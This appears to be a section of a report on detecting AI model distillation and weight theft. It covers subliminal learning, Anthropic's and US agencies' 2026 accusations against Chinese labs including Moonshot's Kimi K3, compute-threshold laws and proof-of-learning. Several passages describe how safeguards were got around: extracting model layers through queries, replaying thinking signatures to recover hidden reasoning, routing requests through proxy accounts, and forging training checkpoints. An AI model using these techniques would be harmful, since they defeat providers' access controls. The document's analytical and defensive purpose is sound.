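In one unusual case, what a student model learns from a teacher's outputs depends on whether their weights share an origin. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the basic experiment. For example, researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes shows a preference for cats too, although its fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

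Cloud's team found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and other researchers found it in a small Gemma model. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student shared a base model.

A simplified calculation shows why a common base matters. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + d, where d is a small change that gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J·d, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction Jᵀ·J·d. The inner product of that step with d is

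d · (Jᵀ·J·d) = |J·d|²

which is never negative. To a first approximation, the student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the two models have different base weights, the teacher's outputs reflect a different J and the guarantee disappears.

An owner might use this to investigate a closed suspect model. The owner would give the teacher an odd, randomly chosen preference and remove every mention of it from the answers customers receive. If the suspect later shows the same preference, it may have started from the same base model. If the owner has never released that base model, this would be a hint that someone stole the weights.

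It would be only a hint, because the preference might have reached the suspect through text that mentioned it. If the suspect lacks the preference, the owner learns almost nothing, because a student built on another base isn't expected to inherit it. The effect may also depend on how the developer trained the student. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. When the suspect's weights are available, the neuron test is a much better way to find a shared base.

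### Choosing the right safeguard

Weights and outputs need different defences against copying. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard reference on weight theft, describes 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights and defines five levels of security. It recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing how many people have access. These measures do little against distillation, because a distiller gets the model's answers by using it as a customer.

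Some defences rely on the size of the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. A limit that would delay the theft of weights for weeks would not detect distillation, because the copied answers take up far less space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, while 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 40 megabytes of text, or one fifty-thousandth as much.

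| Safeguard | Effect on theft of weights | Effect on collection of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies and fewer people with access | Large | None |
| Limits on data leaving the servers that hold the weights | Large | Almost none |
| Query limits and identity checks for customers | Small | Slows it and raises its cost |
| Hiding reasoning traces | None | Students learn less from each answer |

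Query limits protect a small part of the weights. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through ordinary queries, for less than $20. No one has shown that this approach can extract a whole modern model. Hiding a model's reasoning also has a drawback for the defender, because outside auditors then find it harder to identify that model as the teacher.

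An owner who confuses copied weights with copied outputs would choose the wrong safeguard. If it mistakes a distilled model for a stolen one, it may investigate its staff and lock down its servers while the distiller keeps collecting answers. Mistaking stolen weights for distillation is more dangerous, because the owner may restrict customers and leave the breach open. Unlike a distiller, the thief also has the complete original model, which it can run without limits and retrain to remove its safety training.

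If the suspect's weights are public, the owner should therefore begin by comparing them with its own. The comparison takes little compute, and a match would be close to conclusive evidence of copying. The lack of a match is harder to interpret, because a thief could privately generate any amount of text with the stolen model and use it to train a new model from different starting weights. The new model would look like a product of ordinary distillation in every test of weights or behaviour.

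Two kinds of evidence could still point to theft. The first is a sign that the student learned from something no customer could have received, such as the teacher's full hidden reasoning. The second is a strong trace of the teacher in the student without a record of enough queries to explain it, though that trace could also have come through a reseller, a third model or a public dataset. To tell these possibilities apart, the owner would need reliable records of who received which answers, as well as the evidence from the model itself.

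## Access records and the dispute over Kimi K3

Tests on a suspect model can show that a teacher's text reached it, but not who collected the text. The teacher's owner may be able to tell from its access records. Every request to a commercial model has a time, a network address and an account with a payment method, and the owner can search these records for accounts that work together. Anthropic's accusations against Chinese laboratories in 2026 rest mainly on such records. The year's most disputed accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched in July.

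### From accounts to a laboratory

An owner who accuses a laboratory has to show that a group of accounts acts together, that the laboratory controls them, and that they are collecting material for training. Coordination is the easiest of the three to detect. In February 2026, Anthropic said that accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic, with identical patterns and shared payment methods, as if someone were spreading a large job across them. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell providers to watch for new accounts that run at maximum usage from the start and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

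Each kind of record has innocent or at least different explanations.

| Record | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that share a payment card, address or timetable | One operator runs them | A reseller serving unrelated customers |
| Thousands of near-identical prompts | Someone is collecting answers systematically | Software tests, or an app that wraps every request in the same instructions |
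| Metadata that matches named employees | People at the laboratory used the accounts | Ordinary programming help |
| Traffic that follows a company's release schedule | The work served that company's product | Any use of the model that grows before a launch |
| Requests for written-out reasoning or for grades | The answers suit training | Research or evaluation |

Resellers are the main reason coordinated accounts don't identify a laboratory. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese customers reach it through proxy services, also called transfer stations, which open accounts in bulk and pass requests along. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that some accounts in a pool the company linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and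 Xiaomi. An investigator who attributed the whole pool to one laboratory would have blamed it for the others' traffic. Some proxies also use stolen API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model), in which case the account's owner is a victim.

Metadata that points to particular people is much stronger evidence. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

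### From collection to training

None of this shows that anyone trained a model on the answers. A laboratory might compare Claude's answers with its own model's, or use Claude to write software. In the September report, Anthropic accuses laboratories of several such uses as well as distillation. It alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, and that Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, used Claude to grade other models' answers. The report measures traffic in exchanges, which may not all have been used as training examples.

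Access records are more direct evidence of training when a laboratory uses the teacher model to build its training system. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor the training runs. Logs of that work could show which data went into which model. Anthropic hasn't published them, but if it did, they would be stronger evidence than any count of exchanges.

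Even if a laboratory were proven to have trained on the disputed answers, the size of its gain would still be unknown. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a large gain is possible, but those experiments don't measure any laboratory's actual gain from the campaigns. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the disputed answers, which only its developer can do.

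An owner's access records can also contain no trace of a laboratory that distilled its model, because a laboratory that buys transcripts never has to send the model a request. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations from the service's users. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) likewise treats purchased conversations as harder to stop than direct querying.

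### Anthropic's two accounts

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. The report of 10 September covers seven laboratories. All the figures below are minimums reported by Anthropic.

| Laboratory | February account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
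| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high (roughly 860,000 exchanges compared with 250,000).

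The September report also contains a new kind of allegation. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts, most of them to Anthropic's Opus models, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected users of programming tools.

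Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's hidden reasoning. When Claude answers through the API, the customer receives a coded reference to the reasoning, called a thinking signature, which Anthropic's servers use to look up the full text if the conversation continues. According to Anthropic, both companies saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that researchers outside Anthropic had raised a similar suspicion about Kimi and GLM-5.2 in August.

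If the allegation is right, a customer could also have obtained a teacher's full hidden reasoning by replaying signatures, so traces of that reasoning are weaker evidence of stolen weights than they seemed.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic published counts, dates and descriptions of methods for the distillation cases, but not a list of domains and network addresses that other companies can look up, as it did for a network of fraudulent dating apps in the same September report. The February announcement includes one sample prompt, which only approximates the real ones. Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold the rest, such as protecting its detection methods and the privacy of the people in the transcripts. It also has a commercial interest in the accusations and uses them to argue for export controls. The details about employees, accounts and techniques carry some weight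 because they are specific enough for the accused companies to rebut, but they are still Anthropic's description of its own records.

### The government's list and OpenAI's accusation

American officials had made the general accusation before K3 existed. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote a memorandum about industrial-scale distillation campaigns. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he said these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

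The joint advisory of 8 September went further and named six companies. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls the advisory unusually specific about each company. For each one, the agencies name American models and the abilities the company wanted from them. StepFun, for instance, allegedly used nine versions of Claude and GPT to improve the programming and agentic skills of its Step 4 model.

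The list's entry on DeepSeek, as written, conflicts with model release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of the twelve is GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it can't have used GPT-5 to train the original R1, and August is also late for "mid-2025".

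The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek released a revised R1 in May 2025, before GPT-5 came out, and released V3.1 and V3.2 after GPT-5. The list could be accurate for the whole series of models and wrong only in its dates and labels. An auditor still can't use it to tell which teacher influenced which version. Counting all twelve models as teachers of the January 2025 R1 would be especially wrong.

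Moonshot's entry lists 18 source models, including GPT-3, which is obsolete, and GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Anyone can run GPT-OSS-20B without an OpenAI account, so using it hardly extracts a restricted capability. The entry may be closer to a record of every American model that Moonshot used than to a list of unauthorized teachers. It also contains the most direct published claim about K3, that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train it, but the agencies give no evidence for this in the entry.

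OpenAI bases its accusations on its own customers' traffic. In a disclosure to a House of Representatives committee, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs and used third-party routers to get around its restrictions. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. The brief article contains no figures and doesn't link the accusation to a particular Kimi model.

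### The replies

The accused laboratories have mostly stayed silent or let others respond for them. None of the three companies named in February had responded by the time TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, in a letter that Reuters saw, and Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

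*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in that newspaper, is the fullest Chinese reply. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who says that distillation is common in the industry and that Chinese companies progressed by using lawful data and better algorithms. He attributes the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Chen and Zhang also note that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it for using their books.

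China's government has also rejected the claims. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the April memorandum's allegations groundless, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Beijing rejected the September advisory.

Tian is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, but the charge is about false accounts and forbidden uses. Anthropic's treatment of authors may make its complaint hypocritical, but it doesn't affect whether Anthropic identified the accounts correctly. A useful rebuttal would address the records, for example by showing that a reseller's other customers sent the traffic. Even an innocent company would find this difficult, because the accusers have refused to publish account details.

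### Kimi K3 and the name Claude

Moonshot launched K3 on 15 July, according to employee Randy Xian, or on 16 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

Users soon reported that K3 called itself Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports a test of this on 17 July with an empty system prompt. K3 gave its name as Kimi six times out of ten and as Claude four times, while none of the six other models in the comparison gave another model's name. With only ten answers, the true rate at which K3 called itself Claude could have been anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Three days later K3 answered correctly all ten times, and it did not claim to be Claude in any of 40 answers across four versions of the test. The researchers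 suspect that Moonshot had fixed the problem on its servers.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ran a similar study at about the same time. His two reference models, a Qwen and a GPT model, gave 48 answers each, and none identified the model as Claude. Most of the K3 answers that did came from a single wording of the question, so K3's overall rate depends heavily on how often a tester uses that wording.

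Greenblatt also wrote the start of K3's reply and let the model continue it. K3 then produced the dated labels that Anthropic gives to versions of Claude, such as the November 2025 label for Opus 4.5. Claude models never describe themselves by these labels, so K3 can't have learned to use them by imitating Claude's answers about its name. The labels do appear in the technical records that accompany Claude's replies, which a distiller might have kept, and in public code written by developers who use Claude. K3's training data reportedly runs to early 2026, so it could easily include the Opus 4.5 label from the web. A label for a model released after that cutoff would be much harder to explain this way.

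The researchers who ran the 17 July test also told each model "you are Claude" to find out whether K3 had learned more than Claude's name. In test conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced 88% of its answers with a phrase such as "I want to be direct with you", and GPT-5.2 never did. GLM-5.2 used such phrases in 12% of its answers normally and 42% when told it was Claude. K3 used them in 11% with or without the instruction. K3 also used em-dashes in more than 90% of its answers, as GPT-5.2 did, whereas Sonnet used none.

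K3 resembled Claude more in how it tended to behave. It almost never lied when offered a reward for lying, but the same was true of GPT-5.2. Its answers to personality questionnaires were statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet's on seven of eight scales, and GLM's were almost as close. The researchers attribute this to a shared type of well-behaved assistant, which separately trained models could become without copying each other. They conclude that K3's weights contain Claude's self-concept but that this doesn't prove distillation.

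Anthropic later alleged that Moonshot had forwarded requests to Claude. If Moonshot was relaying some of K3's traffic this way in mid-July, some of the answers that named Claude may have been correct, and the name would have disappeared by 20 July because the relaying stopped. This probably isn't the full explanation, because the real Claude doesn't produce Greenblatt's version labels. Anthropic doesn't give the dates of its ten-day example, so outsiders can't tell whether it overlapped with the tests.

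Forwarding can mislead any test that relies on a company's online service. If the service passes a prompt to the teacher, the answer will match the teacher's style, mistakes and probabilities better than any student's could, and it will look to the auditor like a perfect case of distillation. Tests on published weights avoid this problem.

### The fifteen-day objection

On 22 July, Kratsios said on X that Moonshot had carried out "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. He also said Moonshot had built an internal platform for the purpose, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a heist of American intellectual property.

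Xian replied the next day that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained "a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports the exchange and the objections of AI experts, who called the accusations political and reckless. They said that the officials had offered no justification and that a model's output isn't copyrighted.

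Xian's starting date is wrong, or at least incomplete, because Fable 5 had been available earlier. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, on 12 June, and that they returned on 1 July. Customers could therefore use Fable 5 before 12 June, at least 33 days before K3's launch, and again in the last two weeks before the launch.

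The objection would be weak even if 1 July had been the first release. Developers train a large model on general text for months and fine-tune it afterwards, so Moonshot could have added Fable's answers only at the end. At its average rate for May to July, Moonshot would have collected about 3.5 million exchanges in two weeks. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests that a laboratory with a running pipeline can change teachers quickly.

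The dates limit what Fable could have contributed, because Moonshot must have settled K3's design and size, and done most of its general training, before it could have collected much from Fable. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi similarly judges that distillation from Claude is clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story". He points to the model's size and to its preliminary score on a combined index of benchmarks, which lies exactly on the trend for Chinese models. This score makes a sudden jump due to Fable unlikely, but it doesn't show that distillation contributed little, because the earlier models on the trend may have been distilled too.

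The same post mentions, as another clue, that a few early testers found K3 disappointing on security problems. Fable refuses many cybersecurity tasks, so a model distilled from it might be weaker at security than at programming in general. However, one of the testers had seen the same weakness in every open-weight model, and another test placed K3 near GPT-5.5. Weakness at security would fit distillation from Fable but is nearly as likely without it.

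The timing allows for distillation from older Claude models. Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by February, five months before K3's launch. If Moonshot's later traffic was steady, roughly 19 million of the 23 million exchanges from May to July also came before the launch. The rest came too late to affect the model users tried in mid-July.

### Fable or Opus?

Anthropic's report of 10 September is in tension with the advisory issued two days earlier. The agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of Fable data. Anthropic says that only one distillation case involved Fable or its still more capable Mythos models. It describes only Zhipu as targeting Fable, and says Zhipu gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus.

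The two accounts could both be true. Moonshot might have bought Fable's answers from a reseller, or reached the model through a cloud platform that Anthropic can monitor less closely. The agencies may also have intelligence from inside Moonshot, as Kratsios's remark about an internal platform suggests. But Anthropic didn't report that its logs show K3 learned from Fable, so they can't be cited as confirmation. The case that Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale is fairly strong if one accepts Anthropic's attribution, and answers from Opus plausibly went into K3. The claim that K3 learned from Fable rests on statements by American officials.

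### Access and similarity in copyright law

Courts have long dealt with a similar problem when two songs or novels resemble each other. In American copyright law, a claimant without direct proof of copying can show that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities are the kind that copying would explain. The defendant can answer that both works draw on a common source, or that they created theirs independently. Independent creation is a complete defence, however close the resemblance.

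In the comparison with copyright law, provider logs are evidence of access and model tests are evidence of similarity. Shared training data corresponds to a common source, and convergent learning corresponds to independent creation. Some American courts for a time required less similarity when the evidence of access was strong. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court abandoned that rule in 2020, in a case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven", partly because almost everyone can now access almost everything online.

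The abandoned rule was partly right. Strong proof of access raises the odds of distillation before any test, so a moderately convincing test may then be enough. But access doesn't make a similarity stronger evidence. If every capable chatbot shares K3's honesty, that honesty barely changes the odds, whether Moonshot sent Anthropic three requests or 23 million.

The analogy to copyright is limited because copyright protects expression, while a distiller mostly wants ability. Jiang's student model kept its mathematical ability even when the teacher's text was heavily paraphrased, so an auditor who insisted on similar wording would miss the distillation. The experts Shen quotes also reasonably argue that no one may hold copyright in the outputs. A court could still apply the reasoning about access and similarity to a contract claim without treating the outputs as protected works.

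### Evidence that counts only once

Evidence from logs and evidence from models are stronger together because they are usually wrong for different reasons. Anthropic may attribute a reseller's traffic to the wrong laboratory, while someone testing the model may mistake the effects of web text for distillation. Both errors would have to occur for both kinds of evidence to implicate an innocent laboratory. Anthropic named Moonshot in February, so K3's odd answers in July can't have prompted that accusation. The order matters because a provider that searched its records only after a viral screenshot might find some suspicious accounts for almost any large competitor.

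The clues from K3's own text are much less independent of one another. Suppose half of the models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and 10% of other recent models do so because of web text. Seeing the wrong name then multiplies the odds of distillation by five. Suppose the same percentages apply to producing Claude's version labels. If the two habits were independent within each group, seeing both would multiply the odds by 25. But if web pages about Claude cause both, so that each model has either both habits or neither, seeing both multiplies the odds by only five, the same as seeing the name alone.

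Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities, so the advisory may rest partly on Anthropic's own logs, and Kratsios may have relied on the same material in July. The accusations from the White House, three agencies and Anthropic may therefore all draw on one set of records. OpenAI's accusation is more independent because it concerns OpenAI's own services. It makes it more likely that Moonshot distills American models in general, but it is little evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude. Some of K3's habits could even come from OpenAI's models instead, since Greenblatt found the style of K3's hidden reasoning closer to theirs than to Claude's.

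Release dates are most useful for ruling out possible teachers. GPT-5 can't have been a teacher of the original R1, whatever a similarity test finds, because it was released later. Fable was released early enough to have been a teacher of K3, but this is weak evidence that it was, because every laboratory that released a model in July had the same opportunity.

### The test that could settle the Fable claim

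The most informative test that anyone could now publish would check K3's weights against the answers in Anthropic's logs. Chen and Du's shadow-model test would cost too much for a model of K3's size, but a variant of the comparison between delivered and withheld answers needs no shadow models:

1. Anthropic lists the Fable answers that went to accounts it attributes to Moonshot before 15 July, and deposits the list with an independent auditor before anyone tests K3 on it.
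2. The same version of Fable, with the same settings, writes a new answer to each prompt.
3. The auditor computes how probable K3's published weights make each old answer and each new one.
4. The auditor counts how often K3 prefers the old answer.

The old and new answers differ only by chance, so a model that never trained on the old ones should prefer them about half the time, however much it resembles Claude. With 100,000 pairs, preferring the old answers in 51% of them would be more than six standard deviations above chance. Web text would be a poor explanation for this, because most of the prompts and answers would never have been public. Testing an older Kimi model, finished before Fable existed, would show whether the procedure works, since that model should score 50%.

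If K3 clearly preferred the old answers, that would remove most of the doubt that Moonshot trained it on Fable's outputs. A score near 50% would be weaker evidence against this, because Moonshot might have rewritten the answers, used Fable only to grade K3's own attempts, or bought transcripts that aren't on Anthropic's list. Anthropic might also find that it has few Fable answers to list, and the agencies would then need to explain where Moonshot got its data. The auditor could repeat the procedure with Opus answers, since Anthropic appears to have far more of them on record. Because the transcripts contain private information about Moonshot's customers, the auditor would have to work under confidentiality and publish the method and the counts, but not the text.

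## Training records and rules based on training compute

The tests and logs described so far let outsiders investigate a developer. A regulator can also require developers to keep records of how they trained a model. Some laws already require them to track training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and apply extra safety duties to models above a threshold. These laws work less well for distilled models because distillation can add a lot of ability with very little compute.

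### Why laws count operations

A law aimed at the most capable models needs a way to identify them, preferably before release. Developers can't test a model's capabilities until it exists, but they plan their use of chips before training begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that training compute combines a model's size and amount of training data in one number that is fairly easy to estimate. The Commission concedes that this number is an imperfect proxy for capability.

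For a typical language model with P parameters trained on D tokens, the guidelines use the approximation

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 32 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of answers from a teacher with one trillion parameters. Generating the answers doesn't require training the teacher, so each token takes two operations per teacher parameter.

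| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| General training | 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 6 × 32 billion × 10 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Writing those answers | 2 × 1 trillion × 10 billion | 2.0 × 10²² |

The fine-tuning adds one part in 1,500 to the model's training compute. Even 151 million exchanges, the largest collection Anthropic has alleged, would add only about 1% if each contained 1,000 tokens of answers. A regulator who looked only at total compute would not notice the distillation.

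### When distillation saves compute

The example makes distillation look almost free, but somebody had to train the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when distillation is cheaper than ordinary training. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted an equation that predicts how well a student will predict text. In simplified form, the compute for one student is

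C ≈ 6 · N_S · D_S + 2 · N_T · D_S + 6 · N_T · D_T

where N_S and N_T are the sizes of student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The terms are the cost of training the student, running the teacher over the student's data, and training the teacher.

For example, a student with one billion parameters might be trained on 20 billion tokens, using a teacher with seven billion parameters that was trained on 140 billion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations, running the teacher on the student's tokens takes 2.8 × 10²⁰, and training the teacher takes 5.9 × 10²¹. Including the teacher's training makes the total about 16 times as large.

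Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only under two conditions. The teacher must already exist or have other uses, because a developer who wants a single model does better by training it directly. The student's training budget must also stay below a limit that rises with the student's size, because ordinary training always does at least as well given enough data and compute. A stronger teacher doesn't always help, since beyond a certain point the student can no longer imitate it well and gets worse.

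Someone who distills a competitor's model meets the condition about the teacher, because the competitor has already paid to train the teacher. How much compute the distiller saves is less clear. The experiments covered general training from scratch on the teacher's full token probabilities, while a company that distills a closed model usually fine-tunes an existing model on the closed model's text to improve particular skills. The results do show that there is a limit to how much compute a teacher can replace.

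### What the European rules count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the model against theft, but can contest the classification. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments that took effect in July, lists no change to the threshold.

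Under the guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including samples it discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. For distillation, the Commission counts the compute in the equation above for training the student and running the teacher, but not for training the teacher.

Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers raises the total for the model with 32 billion parameters by only 0.7%, or by 7% if the developer kept one answer in ten. The teacher would have to write about 3.5 trillion tokens to push the model over the threshold. Developers who distill a closed model usually don't know the teacher's size, so they can only guess how much compute it used.

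If a developer starts from existing weights, the compute used to train them counts towards the new model's total. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a fine-tuned copy is over the threshold from the start, while a student trained on the original's answers may be far below it. An auditor who mistakes copied weights for copied outputs could therefore put the model in the wrong legal category.

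Obligations under the Act can also depend on who did the distilling. In its guidelines, the Commission treats everything a developer does after a large training run, including distillation, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A small model that the teacher's owner distills may therefore be subject to the teacher's obligations, while a competitor's nearly identical model is not. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how to interpret the Act.

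### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The example model would need about 35 times as much compute to reach the threshold. Most duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The legislature recognised the gap, finding in the statute that models from smaller developers, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

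New York's legislature tried to cover distillation directly in a bill it passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. Under the bill, a model would qualify as a frontier model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, or if its developer distilled it from such a model at a compute cost of over $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

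To apply that clause, the state would have had to prove which model was the teacher and that it had crossed both limits, although developers of closed models rarely publish the figures needed to show this. It would also have had to show that the student was smaller than the teacher and about as capable. A model as large as Kimi K3 might not be smaller than its alleged teachers. A developer who used the teacher only to grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning could argue that this isn't supervised learning. The definition didn't require intent or a breach of terms, so it could have covered a developer who accidentally collected the teacher's text from the web.

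The cost limit would also have excluded many student models. The Commission's guidelines assume that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed in practice. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the example model's general training would cost about $4.9 million and its fine-tuning about $3,200, for a total still below the $5 million limit. The duties also applied only to developers who had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a small company with a single distilled model would have been exempt even if the state had proved everything else.

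New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole article, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that it removed both the distillation clause and the cost limit for frontier models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now defines a frontier model by 10²⁶ operations alone, counted much as in California. A company that only uses other developers' models, for instance through an API, is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

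| Law | Threshold | Role of the teacher | Proof of the teacher's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Writing non-public training data counts, but the teacher's own training does not | Not required, though its size affects the count |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | None in the definition | Not required |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million, or distillation from such a model for over $5 million | Could bring the student under the law | Required for the distillation clause |
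| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | None in the definition | Not required |

Dropping the clause made the New York law easier to enforce, because the state no longer has to resolve the attribution questions that make distillation hard to prove. But it also means that a student model can learn from a frontier model's answers without coming any closer to being regulated.

### Replaying a training run

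A developer who is wrongly accused of distillation can't clear itself with the finished model alone, because a negative test result proves little. It could instead show how it made the model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). With commitments published along the way, it works as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, and records the settings and the data used since the last one.
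2. The developer publishes a cryptographic hash of each item. The hash reveals nothing useful about the item, but would no longer match if anyone changed the item later.
3. A verifier chooses two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them with the recorded data, and checks that the result matches the later checkpoint.

The verifier can't require an exact match, because different chips round numbers differently and the small errors grow. Forgers can exploit this tolerance. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Rui Zhang and colleagues fabricated a series of checkpoints leading to a finished model, then altered the training data slightly until each replay ended close enough to the next checkpoint. The forgery took less computing than honest training. Several of the original method's inventors later found further attacks and concluded, in *Proof-of-Learning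 is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), that the method offered no firm guarantee.

One remedy is to remove the tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the developer compute at higher precision than necessary and record how it rounded borderline numbers. They could then reproduce training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, though only for small models such as GPT-2.

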